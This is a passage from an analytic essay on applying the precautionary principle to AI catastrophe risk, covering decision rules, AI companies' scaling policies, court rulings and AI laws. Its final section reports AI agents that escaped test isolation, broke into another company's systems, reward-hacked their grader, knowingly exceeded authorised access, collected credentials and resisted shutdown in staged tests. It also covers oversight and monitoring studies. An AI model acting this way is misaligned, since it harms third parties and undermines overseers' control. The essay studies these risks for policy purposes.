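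One of these proofs depends on the rule that two acts are equally acceptable if they are equally likely to end in catastrophe. That conflicts with the obvious idea that we should choose the one with better ordinary results. Supporters can avoid this proof by dropping the rule and letting ordinary benefits break ties, as Stewart partly concedes. His other result does not use the rule, but it does depend on a weaker form of the trade-off condition, which supporters can still reject.

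These theorems show that people cannot give absolute priority to preventing catastrophe and also trade it off against ordinary benefits. A government that refuses a further small reduction in the danger because it would mean giving up too much has already made such a trade-off, and should stop claiming that safety comes before everything else. The theorems don't show that precaution is irrational.

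Peterson would keep precaution as a guide to belief instead of action. According to *The Precautionary Principle and Expert Disagreement*, his proposal includes a preference for false alarms over missed dangers and a requirement to consider all expert views. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that systematically discounting evidence on one side could distort people's beliefs in the long run. If officials believe that p is 10% when their evidence supports 2%, they will misjudge how urgent AI is compared with other dangers. They would do better to keep their estimate at 2% and choose a cautious decision rule.

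### Where Jonas's rule belongs

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces this kind of rule for belief back to Jonas, because he gives pessimistic forecasts more weight than optimistic ones. But his advice to treat some doubtful possibilities as if they were certain makes more sense as a rule for action. For example, a person can treat a gun as loaded while believing it probably isn't.

Jonas's rule differs from expected-value reasoning because he allows no benefit to outweigh a well-founded danger to humanity. Like maximin, it focuses on the worst case. But maximin rejects a precaution that might fail, because extinction plus the burden of a failed precaution is worse than extinction alone. Nothing in Jonas's argument suggests that this burden should matter once humanity has ended.

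Peterson formulated a closer match in 2003, a rule that excludes any option with a non-zero probability of an outcome below a certain level. If we replace "a non-zero probability" with "a sufficiently well-founded possibility", we get something very like Jonas's axiom. The modified rule clearly forbids a company from building an AI system that would stake humanity's existence, unless not building it would also do so.

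The worked example is harder because the danger remains whether or not the government takes the precaution. If 5% is still a well-founded possibility of extinction, the axiom rules out both options and can't help the government choose between them. Jonas needs another rule for cases where every option is dangerous.

In *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, Stefánsson (2024) examines a decision rule that would fit what is known. Paul Bartha and Tyler DesRoches proposed it, and Steel and Bartha developed it. Under this rule, a decision-maker always chooses the option with the lowest probability of catastrophe and considers ordinary costs and benefits only to break ties. In the worked example, the government should therefore take the precaution whether it costs 1 unit or 5,000. It does not need to know the probability of catastrophe, p, only that the precaution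 lowers it.

The rule's drawback is that it gives the smallest reduction in the danger priority over any benefit. A government following it would have to give up a cure for cancer to lower the probability of extinction from 5% to 4.999999%. Stefánsson finds such absolute priority very hard to believe. Bartha and his colleagues defend the rule partly as a practical approximation for cases where nobody can specify the probabilities and values precisely enough to do better.

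Stefánsson also shows that the rule works badly for harms that come in degrees. Suppose a government counts a pandemic as catastrophic if a certain number of patients need intensive care. If its experts expect one patient fewer, the rule allows the government to weigh the danger against the economic cost of a lockdown. But if a single unreliable expert then suggests that the number might be reached, no economic benefit could justify avoiding the lockdown, even though the two outcomes differ by only one patient. Making the threshold vague does not help, because the government might then prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, or find that the rule forbids every option.

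Extinction may be different, since humanity either survives or doesn't. Jonas's rule therefore has a relatively clear threshold when it protects humanity's existence. His case is weaker when he extends the rule to humanity's "essence", because people can lose their freedom gradually. If they hand over one decision after another to AI systems, it is hard to say which one crosses the threshold, and implausible that everything should depend on that one decision.

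In the worked example, Jonas's rule with this addition and expected-value reasoning lead to different choices only when the precaution costs 100 units and the probability is 0.4%. They agree in the other three cases, where the precaution costs 1 unit or the probability is 10%. A government can therefore leave open whether to accept Jonas's absolute priority unless a precaution is expensive and the danger is well founded but unlikely.

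## How companies, courts and legislators set their triggers

Since 2023 the leading AI companies have published policies that name the capabilities that will lead them to add safeguards, and lawmakers have begun to write similar conditions into statutes. Most of these triggers require something close to a grounded possibility of catastrophe, although the wording of some would also cover a mere possibility. Almost none of them is defined as a probability of catastrophe.

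### Two precautionary decisions in 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under stricter protections than its earlier models had needed. The protections are meant for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had not established that Opus 4 could give such help, but "could not rule out the need" for the protections.

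Anthropic had some evidence, because Opus 4 did clearly better than its predecessor on some of the tasks that testers use as stand-ins for weapons work, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4, improved less, and Anthropic left it under the ordinary protections. Anthropic was therefore acting on a grounded possibility and not merely on an inability to rule out danger, which could have applied to both models. However, outsiders could not fully check how the harm would happen, because the company withheld details of the attacks it feared so that it would not help anyone carry them out.

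Under the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* then in force, Anthropic could keep the ordinary protections for a model only if the model's capabilities were "sufficiently far away" from the threshold. Anthropic therefore had to strengthen the protections if it could not show that a model was far enough from the threshold, even if it had not shown that the model had reached it.

The precautions imposed a fairly small burden. Anthropic added software that screens conversations and blocks a narrow class of weapons-related help, along with more than 100 security controls against theft of the model. The screening required a moderate amount of extra computing and sometimes blocked legitimate requests. Anthropic also said it might remove the protections if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

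Two months later OpenAI released ChatGPT agent, which can browse the web and carry out tasks for its user. OpenAI treated it as having "High" capability in biology and chemistry, which the company defines as the ability to meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI said it had no "definitive evidence" that the agent could do this and was taking a precautionary approach. Its test results gave weaker grounds for precaution than Anthropic's, because the agent did about as well as o3, an earlier model that OpenAI had not classified as High. But OpenAI had said in June that it expected its upcoming models to reach that level. In August it again cited precaution when it classified GPT-5's reasoning model as High.

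Fortune (2025) wrote that the classification meant the agent could give novices meaningful help, which OpenAI said it had not established. A company that expects such headlines has a reason to wait for proof. However, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit that works on nuclear and biological dangers, praised OpenAI in *Risky Business* for acting without definitive evidence.

### What "cannot rule out" demands as tests saturate

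A company can rule out a danger if a model fails a test that every dangerous model would pass. As models improve, harmless ones start to pass too, and the test can no longer be used to distinguish them from dangerous ones. Testers call such a test *saturated*.

Suppose that one model in ten is dangerous and that every dangerous model passes the test. If only 5% of harmless models pass, the probability that a model which passes is dangerous is

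0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05) ≈ 0.69, or 69%.

If 90% of harmless models pass, it is

0.1 ÷ (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.90) ≈ 0.11, or 11%.

In the second case a pass is hardly evidence of danger, since the probability was 10% before the test, but the company still cannot rule the danger out. *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a summary of Anthropic's announcement of the new version, calls this a "zone of ambiguity", in which a model passes the tests but nobody has shown that the risk is high.

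Taken literally, "cannot rule out" is a trigger based on mere possibility. Every new model meets it, and meets it sooner if the company tests carelessly. This does little harm if the measure is a minor safeguard, which companies would then apply to every model. It would matter a great deal if the measure were a halt to development, because no later test could rule out the danger and end the halt. For a burdensome measure, a company should also need some positive evidence of danger, as Anthropic had for Opus 4.

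A company can also make the trigger too hard to meet by accepting weak evidence of safety. *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, by the non-profit evaluator METR, examined Anthropic's February 2026 assessment of whether its models could automate research. It found that Anthropic relied mainly on an internal survey of 16 staff because Claude Opus 4.6 had saturated most of the relevant tests. The staff knew the model well, but they worked for the company that wanted to release it.

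Anthropic found a better solution for the danger that a model might sabotage the company's work. It promised that for every future model more capable than Opus 4.5, it would write the kind of risk report its policy required above the next threshold, "so as not to rely on difficult and subjective assessments" of capability. The company could then assess whether a model was safe without first having to decide whether it had crossed the threshold. In its report on Opus 4.6, Anthropic rated the risk of sabotage "very low but not negligible".

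Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known chemical or biological weapon. In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, the company judges that the newer model could do this. It thinks, "with some uncertainty", that the model does not yet meet the higher threshold of replacing the rare experts needed to develop a new chemical or biological weapon.

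### How the 2026 frameworks word their thresholds

Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in effect since July, includes a threshold for AI systems that people rely on heavily and that have access to sensitive assets. A system crosses it once it is "plausible" that the system could carry out sabotage that makes a later global catastrophe substantially more likely. At first a developer may need only a simple argument for safety, such as that the system is not capable enough. As the risk becomes "harder to rule out", the developer needs stronger evidence, such as monitoring and tests of whether the system tends to deceive people.

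This is a good way to word a possibility trigger because the developer's obligations increase with the evidence. But the policy doesn't define "plausible", so Anthropic decides when the threshold has been met.

OpenAI and Google use similar language. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, OpenAI tracks a danger only if it can identify a causal pathway to severe harm and other conditions are met. The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets thresholds at the capability levels where a model may pose a heightened risk of severe harm if nobody takes precautions. Neither company says how probable the harm must be.

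Anthropic has also loosened the link between its triggers and the measures they require. Until February 2026 it was committed to adding whatever safeguards would reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level, regardless of what its competitors did. It now separates its own plans from more demanding recommendations for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to following alone. It promises to delay development if it is clearly ahead with a highly capable model and cannot make a strong case that the catastrophic risk is contained. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, wrote in the post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that he expected the change to upset people who had valued the "hard commitments", although he pointed out that the company had always been able to revise them.

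Anthropic's reason for the change is that if a careful company pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the world may become less safe. Anthropic accepts that this has not happened yet but considers it "likely enough" to prepare for. It should have to support that forecast, as well as its claims about the dangers its thresholds cover, because otherwise a company could drop any precaution by pointing to a reckless competitor.

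### A threshold that Anthropic met by expectation

Another of Anthropic's thresholds concerns AI that speeds up AI research. AI that improves the systems doing the research might accelerate progress until every other danger arrives faster than anyone can prepare for it. One way to meet the threshold is for Anthropic to "observe or expect" progress at double the fastest sustained rate it saw before AI contributed significantly. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and likely that progress will accelerate further.

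The policy defines doubling as two years' progress in one. If a normal year makes training nine times more effective through more computing power and better algorithms, a year at double speed makes it

9 × 9 = 81 times

more effective, and not just 18 times.

In August 2026 Anthropic reported an acceleration of less than a factor of two. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) says that METR, which saw an unredacted report, calculated a factor of 1.97 from the company's own figures. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) considered it plausible that models in use on 15 July had already crossed the threshold, although most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned against this. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, argued from the published evidence in *AI is dramatically accelerating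 AI research right now* (2026) that Anthropic had crossed it.

On 10 November Anthropic told American financial regulators that it had met the threshold. It based this on what it expected from future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. Zinner explains that by the time a benchmark shows faster progress, the research behind it is already finished, so a company that waits for the benchmark will take its precautions late.

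Outsiders cannot easily check a forecast. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) notes that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations. AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. This is similar to the policy's threshold, but the policy uses a different baseline and requires automation to be a plausible cause.

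METR agreed with Anthropic that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe. A company may have crossed a threshold even if its models are not yet very dangerous, because the threshold is an early warning that the conditions for a catastrophe are developing. Anyone who waited for a high probability of catastrophe before acting would lose the benefit of that warning.

### Does Amodei argue from possibility or probability?

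Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for slower progress in September 2026, within days of Hubinger's post. Amodei (2026) explains in *We Must Pace the Frontier* what changed his mind but, unlike Hubinger, gives no probability.

Amodei had two concerns. One was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. The other was an incident involving OpenAI and the AI company Hugging Face, in which a swarm of AI agents attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and tried to hack the software grading them. The agents did little damage, but Amodei argues that a more capable swarm with similar motives "could have caused catastrophic damage". He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers and cause hundreds of billions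 of dollars of damage.

Amodei argues from a grounded possibility. He describes a mechanism, cites an incident in which part of it occurred, and says the conditions for it are growing. The incident is much better evidence for the first step, in which agents attack systems they were not asked to attack, than for the later ones. Even the takeover of the internet would fall outside Jonas's axiom unless it threatened humanity as a whole.

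In *P(doom)*, the programmer Armin Ronacher (2026) agrees with Amodei's observations and, to a large degree, with his concerns. He found figures of 10% to 25% attributed to Amodei on Wikipedia, but he appreciated the scenario rather than the figures, because it was "not a huge stretch". But he does not expect AI to cause extinction, and he opposes Amodei's remedy because he thinks it would let a few American companies decide who may use a powerful technology. He would rather have companies publish their models.

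Amodei relies on rough judgements of likelihood when he defends the measure. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023 because models were then too weak for researchers to learn much from them about controlling later ones. He argues that an extra year or two of research could now greatly reduce the risk. This claim about how well the precaution would work needs its own evidence.

In November, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that building AI is not like rolling dice with a "fixed, random probability of disaster", because the danger depends on how people build and govern it. This is a good objection to quoting one p(doom) as if nothing could change it, but not to using probabilities in general. An airline's accident rate also depends on how well it maintains its aircraft, which is one reason to measure the rate.

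### The Pfizer judgment

Companies can choose their own wording, but a government that restricts a business may have to defend its trigger in court. The leading European case concerns virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers added to animal feed to make livestock grow faster. The Council of the European Union banned this use in 1998 because it feared that bacteria in animals would become resistant, and that the resistance would spread to people and make related medicines useless. Nobody had proved that resistance was reaching patients this way, and the EU's own scientific committee had concluded that there was no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, which had raised the concern. Pfizer, the drug's maker, challenged the ban.

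The EU's Court of First Instance (now the General Court) dismissed the challenge in *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* in September 2002. It held that authorities need not wait for conclusive evidence that a risk is real, but may not take a "purely hypothetical approach" to risk or rely on scientifically unverified conjecture. The scientific data available when the measure is taken must adequately support the existence of the risk, even if they do not fully demonstrate it.

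The court therefore required more than a mere possibility of harm, but not proof. The Council had a described mechanism, evidence of resistant bacteria in animals, and laboratory evidence that resistance could spread between bacteria. That evidence is close to the standard for a grounded possibility.

The court described risk as a function of the probability of harm, and said that public authorities must decide on the "critical probability threshold" above which society should not accept the risk. But it did not require the Council to state a figure. It regarded the acceptable level of risk as a political decision for the institutions that answer to the public.

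The court also let the Council depart from its scientific committee's conclusion, provided its reasons met at least the same scientific standard. Under the same rule, a government could restrict AI against the advice of a sceptical panel, but it would need equally good evidence, and a survey of p(doom) estimates would hardly be enough. A rule against releasing models that help novices make known pathogens would probably survive a court challenge. A ban on superintelligence would be harder to defend, because a court would have to decide how far incidents with today's systems support claims about systems nobody has built.

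### Proportionate and provisional measures

The European Commission's 2000 guidance covers what authorities may do once the trigger is met. Their measures should be proportionate to the level of protection they have chosen and should not aim for zero risk, which is rarely achievable. They should treat comparable situations alike, stay consistent with earlier measures in similar areas, and examine the costs and benefits of both acting and not acting.

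The Commission also regards precautionary measures as provisional. Authorities should review a measure as new data arrive and keep it only while the science remains incomplete or inconclusive and the risk is still too high for society to accept. They may also assign responsibility for producing the missing evidence, often to the company that wants to sell the product.

Anthropic's decision about Opus 4 fits this guidance well because the company chose narrow safeguards, kept testing and said what would lead it to remove them. An indefinite moratorium on AI would fit only if the governments imposing it said what evidence would be enough to lift it and who had to provide that evidence.

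Reviews are less useful against irreversible mistakes, which Jonas designed his rule to prevent. If a government lifts a restriction too early and a superintelligence escapes control, the government cannot put the restriction back.

### What the AI laws require

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic risks". A code of practice published in July 2025 describes one way to comply. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk. South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect later that month.

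| Instrument | Models covered | Size of harm | How likely the harm must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Presumed for training above 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Large-scale harm to health, safety, rights or society | "Actual or reasonably foreseeable" |
| California SB 53 | Training above 10<sup>26</sup> operations | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion of damage, in one incident | "Foreseeable and material" |
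| South Korea AI Basic Act | Training above a level set by decree | No figure | No standard |

"Foreseeable" excludes dangers nobody could have anticipated, and "material" presumably excludes trivial ones. Together, the words suggest that a risk must be a grounded possibility and meet a rough minimum likelihood, but the statute gives no figure and courts have not yet decided what the minimum is.

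Under California's SB 53, a developer's duties begin when it trains a model with enough computing power, and the heaviest ones apply if its yearly revenue also exceeds $500 million. The law's definition of catastrophic risk determines what the developer has to write about, but not when its duties begin. The developer chooses its own thresholds for deciding whether a model could pose such a risk, and publishes them in its framework. California can fine a developer for breaking its own framework, but the law does not set a level of danger at which the developer must withhold a model.

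The European code requires more of the companies that sign it. They must consider four dangers in particular: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of human control. They must estimate the probability and severity of each, decide in advance how much risk they will accept, allow a safety margin, and go ahead only if the risk is acceptable. But the estimates may be in words instead of numbers, and each company sets its own criteria for acceptable risk. The code also invokes the precautionary principle for dangers that science cannot yet fully assess, and says that companies should consider where current trends in AI development are leading.

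Legislators have considered stricter triggers. In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, which would have forbidden developers to release a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of causing or enabling critical harm. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (Druzin, Boute and Ramsden, 2025) quotes an official analysis that describes the bill's purpose as reducing catastrophic risks from models "so advanced that they are not yet known to exist". Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because he thought regulation should be based on empirical analysis of how AI systems and their capabilities were developing. New York's legislature passed a similar prohibition in 2025, but after negotiations with the governor the state adopted wording close to that of California's enacted law. New York's law is due to take effect in January 2027.

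The same term can also refer to very different dangers. Anthropic's policy uses "catastrophic risk" for threats such as extinction or the destabilisation of global systems, and the company addresses the definition in California's SB 53 in separate documents. If a model helped to kill 60 people, that could be a catastrophe under SB 53 but fall far short of one under the policy.

### Does international law already require action?

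Druzin and colleagues, all law professors at the Chinese University of Hong Kong, argue that states have a legal duty to regulate AI even though nobody knows how likely it is to cause extinction. They base this duty on three claims taken together: experts generally agree that the risk is not zero; the precautionary principle is a general principle of international law, so scientific uncertainty does not excuse inaction; and human rights law obliges states to protect life as well as to refrain from taking it.

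In 2018 the UN Human Rights Committee, which monitors the main treaty on civil and political rights, said that states' duty to protect life extends to "reasonably foreseeable threats". A government that had good evidence of a danger to its whole population and did nothing would struggle to show that it had met this duty.

The status of the precautionary principle is less secure. In the dispute over growth hormones, the World Trade Organization's appeals body declined to decide whether the principle had become part of general international law. In 2011 a chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea saw only a trend in that direction. The Rio Declaration's statement that uncertainty is no excuse for delay also does not go as far as saying that an uncertain danger creates a duty to act.

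The claim that the risk is not zero is the weakest part of the argument. A duty based on that claim alone would lead to the contradiction Manson found. The professors could avoid this by arguing that the danger is foreseeable, but they would then have to defend a mechanism and the evidence for it.

They also attribute the results of two surveys to one group. They report that over a third of AI researchers in a 2022 survey thought AI could cause a catastrophe as bad as nuclear war, and that "these respondents" put the odds of an existential catastrophe at 10% or higher. Their footnote cites two surveys. Language researchers in the first were asked whether such a catastrophe was plausible, but not for its odds. The 10% comes from AI Impacts, which put a different question to a different group.

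Even if the duty exists, it leaves states free to choose how to meet it, and a government could claim to do so by paying for research. The duty would also be hard to enforce, partly because China, one of the two leading AI powers, has signed but never ratified the treaty on civil and political rights. The argument may be more useful to people who want their own government to explain its inaction than to those seeking an order from an international court.

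### Should regulators set a numerical limit?

In May 2025 the physicist Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, called on AI companies to calculate, before they build a superintelligence, the probability that they will lose control of it. He wants a percentage rather than an assurance that the company feels good about the risk. He calls this probability the *Compton constant*, after the story about Arthur Compton and the Trinity test. That story is a poor precedent because Bethe rejected it and the physicists' report gave no odds.

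Tegmark and three colleagues attempted part of such a calculation in "Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight" (2025). They studied whether a weaker AI system could supervise a stronger one, using four games in which one side tries to deceive or defeat the other. With a gap in ability equivalent to that between two chess players when the better one is expected to score about 91%, they estimated that supervision would succeed 52% of the time in a debate, but only 9% of the time in a game about a rogue AI's plans. The work shows that supervision becomes harder as the gap grows. It does not give the probability of losing control of a real system, because that depends heavily on which game resembles reality, and a company would have other safeguards.

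Regulators in other fields do use numerical limits. Aviation authorities expect a failure that would destroy an airliner to occur less than about once in a billion flight hours. In a 1980 case about the industrial chemical benzene, the leading opinion in the US Supreme Court held that the workplace safety agency must find a "significant risk" before tightening its limits. The justices wrote that a one-in-a-billion chance of a fatal cancer from a drink of water is plainly not significant, but that a reasonable person might well consider one in a thousand significant. They added that the requirement was no "mathematical straitjacket" and that the agency did not need anything like scientific certainty.

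These regulators have failure rates, animal experiments or medical records to work from. Without such data on loss of control, a company could meet a limit of one in a million on paper by choosing favourable assumptions, and an inspector could not prove the company wrong. This is a good reason to leave such limits out of the law for now, and it helps explain why the numbers in AI statutes refer to deaths, damage, revenue and computing power. Companies rate likelihood in words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), for example, argues in one section that a severe hidden flaw in its models' goals is "very unlikely".

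Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed a compromise in "Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI" (2024). A company would first decide how much risk is acceptable, in numbers if possible, and use that to choose the capabilities at which it must act. Day-to-day decisions would then depend mainly on capability tests, which are more reliable than risk estimates. Companies would have to explain why they put a threshold where they did, which they can avoid by using words like "plausible".

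Amodei's proposals for legislation include a different kind of numerical limit, a speed limit on AI progress to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. METR's figure of 1.97, just under the threshold of two, shows that people will argue about speeds too. But an evaluator with access to a company's records can at least measure how fast its models have been improving, which nobody can yet do for the probability that the company will lose control of them.

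## Three AI catastrophe claims taken through the procedure

People have claimed that we could lose control of AI agents, that AI could help start a nuclear war by accident, and that a future AI will punish anyone who did not help create it. The stakes in all three claims are enormous, but asking the five questions in order leads to very different conclusions about each.

### Loss of control: the claim and the numbers

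AI agents are systems that carry out long tasks with little supervision. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an evidence review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes loss of control as a situation where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible.

Jonas's rule covers loss of control only if it is irreversible. If people could regain control, even after great harm, humanity would survive with its freedom intact, and the case for precaution would have to rest on ordinary grounds. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) points out that even an irreversible loss of control need not end in extinction. It might instead leave people permanently marginalised, which Jonas's axiom covers only through the word "essence".

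There is no usable estimate of how likely loss of control is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that experts disagree widely about the likelihood because they disagree about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will use them. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) examines eight properties that an uncontrollable system would need. It does not combine them into one estimate because no validated model describes how they interact, whereas Carlsmith assumed such a model when he multiplied his probabilities.

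The case therefore has to depend on the mechanism and the evidence. People would lose control in the way most fear only if agents were capable enough, pursued goals their developers did not intend, had the access to act on those goals, and kept going when people tried to stop them.

### Are agents capable enough?

In February 2026 the *International AI Safety Report 2026* answered no. Agents consistently failed at longer tasks, lost track of their progress and could not pass the identity checks needed to rent computing power. But the length of the tasks they could complete had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In one laboratory study, a model was told that certain code was its own and, when it had the opportunity, copied that code to new servers.

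METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI to assess whether agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small one, but could not have made it highly robust against attempts to shut it down. The report may be somewhat too mild, because any of the companies could have left the exercise without anyone being told, and METR admits that it held back some unflattering claims it could not solidly defend.

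The July incident that alarmed Amodei soon made the February assessment outdated. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), agents being tested on their hacking ability got past the controls meant to isolate them, shared their discoveries and broke into Hugging Face's systems. They divided the work among themselves and continued for days.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to automating AI research are growing quickly and getting harder to measure.

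Agents have been observed breaking into real systems and cooperating, but the claim that they could keep themselves running for months against determined opposition is an extrapolation. Uuk and colleagues found only two studies worth assessing on whether agents can replicate without help, and their results conflicted.

### Do their goals diverge from their developers'?

Uuk and colleagues examined 19 studies in total on the eight properties. Three team members independently rated whether each study measured what it was meant to measure, whether it covered the whole property and whether its results would hold outside the laboratory. They rated six properties "weakly plausible", including deception, self-preservation and *reward hacking* (scoring well by a route the developers did not intend). The label describes the strength and direction of the evidence and is not a probability, so it is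 close to a grade for how well grounded a possibility is.

The individual studies show why the grade is low. In one, models trained on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to cheat at later tampered with their own reward, but in fewer than 1% of cases. Further training did not eliminate the behaviour. In another, some of the 16 models tested in staged crises acted to avoid being shut down. But the scenario left harmful action as the only way for a model to achieve its goal, so the models may simply have been solving the problem they were given. No study scored well on whether its results would hold in real use.

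Nobody staged the July incident, which makes it valuable evidence despite the reduced safeguards under which the models were running. OpenAI attributes it largely to reward hacking, because the agents were looking for the answers to their test. Its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other came from those 198. An unsolved task was therefore

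(0.93 ÷ 198) ÷ (0.07 ÷ 700) ≈ 47

times as likely to come up as one that some model had solved before. Much of the misbehaviour came from agents that would not give up on tasks they could not do. This suggests a narrower problem than a general hostility to human control, and a cheap remedy, which is to train agents to stop and report failure.

More worryingly, some agents noted in their written reasoning that attacking another company was probably unauthorised, and went ahead. Others stopped working on their own task and collected access and credentials that might be useful to the group, as the theory of instrumental convergence predicts. Their original goal was only a test score, which they did not improve.

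Better training has not removed the problem. Anthropic said its Claude Mythos Preview model appeared to be the best aligned it had released, but found that it still sometimes took concerning actions to get round obstacles. The model's greater skill also made it better at working around restrictions. A more capable model can be more dangerous even if it misbehaves less often. After the summer's incidents, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low". Outsiders have had little chance to check such ratings. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's own report, and Anthropic could have vetoed the review, although it removed nothing.

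Good behaviour in tests is also becoming weaker evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that models now regularly recognise when they are being tested. Uuk and colleagues are more sceptical. They rate situational awareness, a model's ability to use knowledge about itself and its circumstances, as "weakly implausible". Their reasons are that the best study they found pointed against it and that a model may recognise a public test only because the test was in its training data. But they only covered models released up to mid-2025, and a model that recognises a test from memory can still behave differently in it.

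So agents do pursue goals that nobody intended, but it is still conjecture that an agent will acquire a lasting goal that conflicts with human survival. People could also supply such a goal themselves. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that control could be lost if somebody deliberately releases a highly independent system.

### Can agents act on those goals?

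An agent that answers customers' questions can do much less damage than one with access to a cloud computing platform. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three factors that affect how much damage an agent can do: how important the systems around it are, what it can reach and what it has permission to do. Competition encourages companies to use agents in more important systems and to give them more access and permissions, because restricting them takes time and money.

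The agents in July went beyond the access they had been given. OpenAI has also described two incidents in which its models reached the public internet during tests run by outside partners, which it blames on a combination of the test setup and the models' increased capability. So agents have obtained access that nobody meant them to have, at least where safeguards were reduced. The claim that they could take control of power grids, weapons or factories on a scale that threatened everyone is conjecture.

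### Would people fail to correct them?

The July incident also provides the best evidence on correction. OpenAI dates the first unauthorised message between agents to 12 May. One of its teams noticed the messages and some forbidden internet access in late May, but the people who handled a related security problem on 5 July did not know what that team had seen. They repaired the damage without understanding the cause, and the agents were back online by 8 July. A security alert led to the discovery on 19 July, almost ten weeks after the first message and three days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in.

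Agents can do a lot in that time. The Decoder reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions in two and a half days, nearly five a minute. *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online* (Stan, 2026) reports a separate case, in which an agent that had reached the internet from a training environment ran for two and a half hours before the company stopped it.

But OpenAI did stop them once it understood what was happening. It shut down the test runs, locked away the model mainly responsible and delayed its largest training runs. A permanent loss of control would require agents to survive while people knew about them and tried hard to remove them, and none of these incidents shows that.

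METR's president told a Senate subcommittee that policymakers need reliable information about what people have actually observed from AI systems, in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents* (2026). On the evidence so far, the four steps look like this:

| Step | Observed | Extrapolated | Conjecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | Breaking into real systems and cooperating for days | Running for months despite opposition | Overpowering all human resistance |
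| Divergent goals | Cheating, and knowingly exceeding the assigned task | The same behaviour in ordinary use by more capable agents | A lasting goal that conflicts with human survival |
| Access | Reaching the internet and another company's systems | Reaching critical infrastructure | Controlling enough infrastructure to do without people |
| Failed correction | Weeks of delay and one failed repair | Longer delays as agents become faster and more numerous | Permanent failure |

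### The sceptics' case

Narayanan and Kapoor, who reject p(doom) as a guide to policy, make the strongest case against the mechanism itself in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025). They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new tools slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They also distinguish capability from power, arguing that a system, however capable, has little power until people give it some, and that people will not let it run anything important until it has proved reliable at less important tasks. In their view, a system that misunderstood its instructions badly enough to destroy the world would have failed at ordinary work long before, and its owner would have withdrawn it.

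On this view, giving AI the right goals is one of many safeguards. Companies can also limit what a system can access, monitor it, audit it and install automatic cut-offs, as other industries do with dangerous machinery. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero. They recommend trying to find out while making society more resilient.

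Much about the July incident fits this account. The agents exploited ordinary security weaknesses, and OpenAI's remedies include familiar ones such as stronger isolation and less internet access. The agents were also clumsy. They got in each other's way, and many kept attacking Hugging Face for days after finding the answer they needed. Moody (2026) objects in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* that calling agents "rogue" treats software as a person and obscures what went wrong.

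However, the incident is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI has only the power people give it, since these agents gained access that OpenAI had tried to deny them. Slow adoption does not protect against a system still inside its developer's laboratory. OpenAI, which knows as much about these systems as anyone, took ten weeks to discover what its agents were doing. Ordinary safeguards may well be enough, but only if companies have them in place before they are needed.

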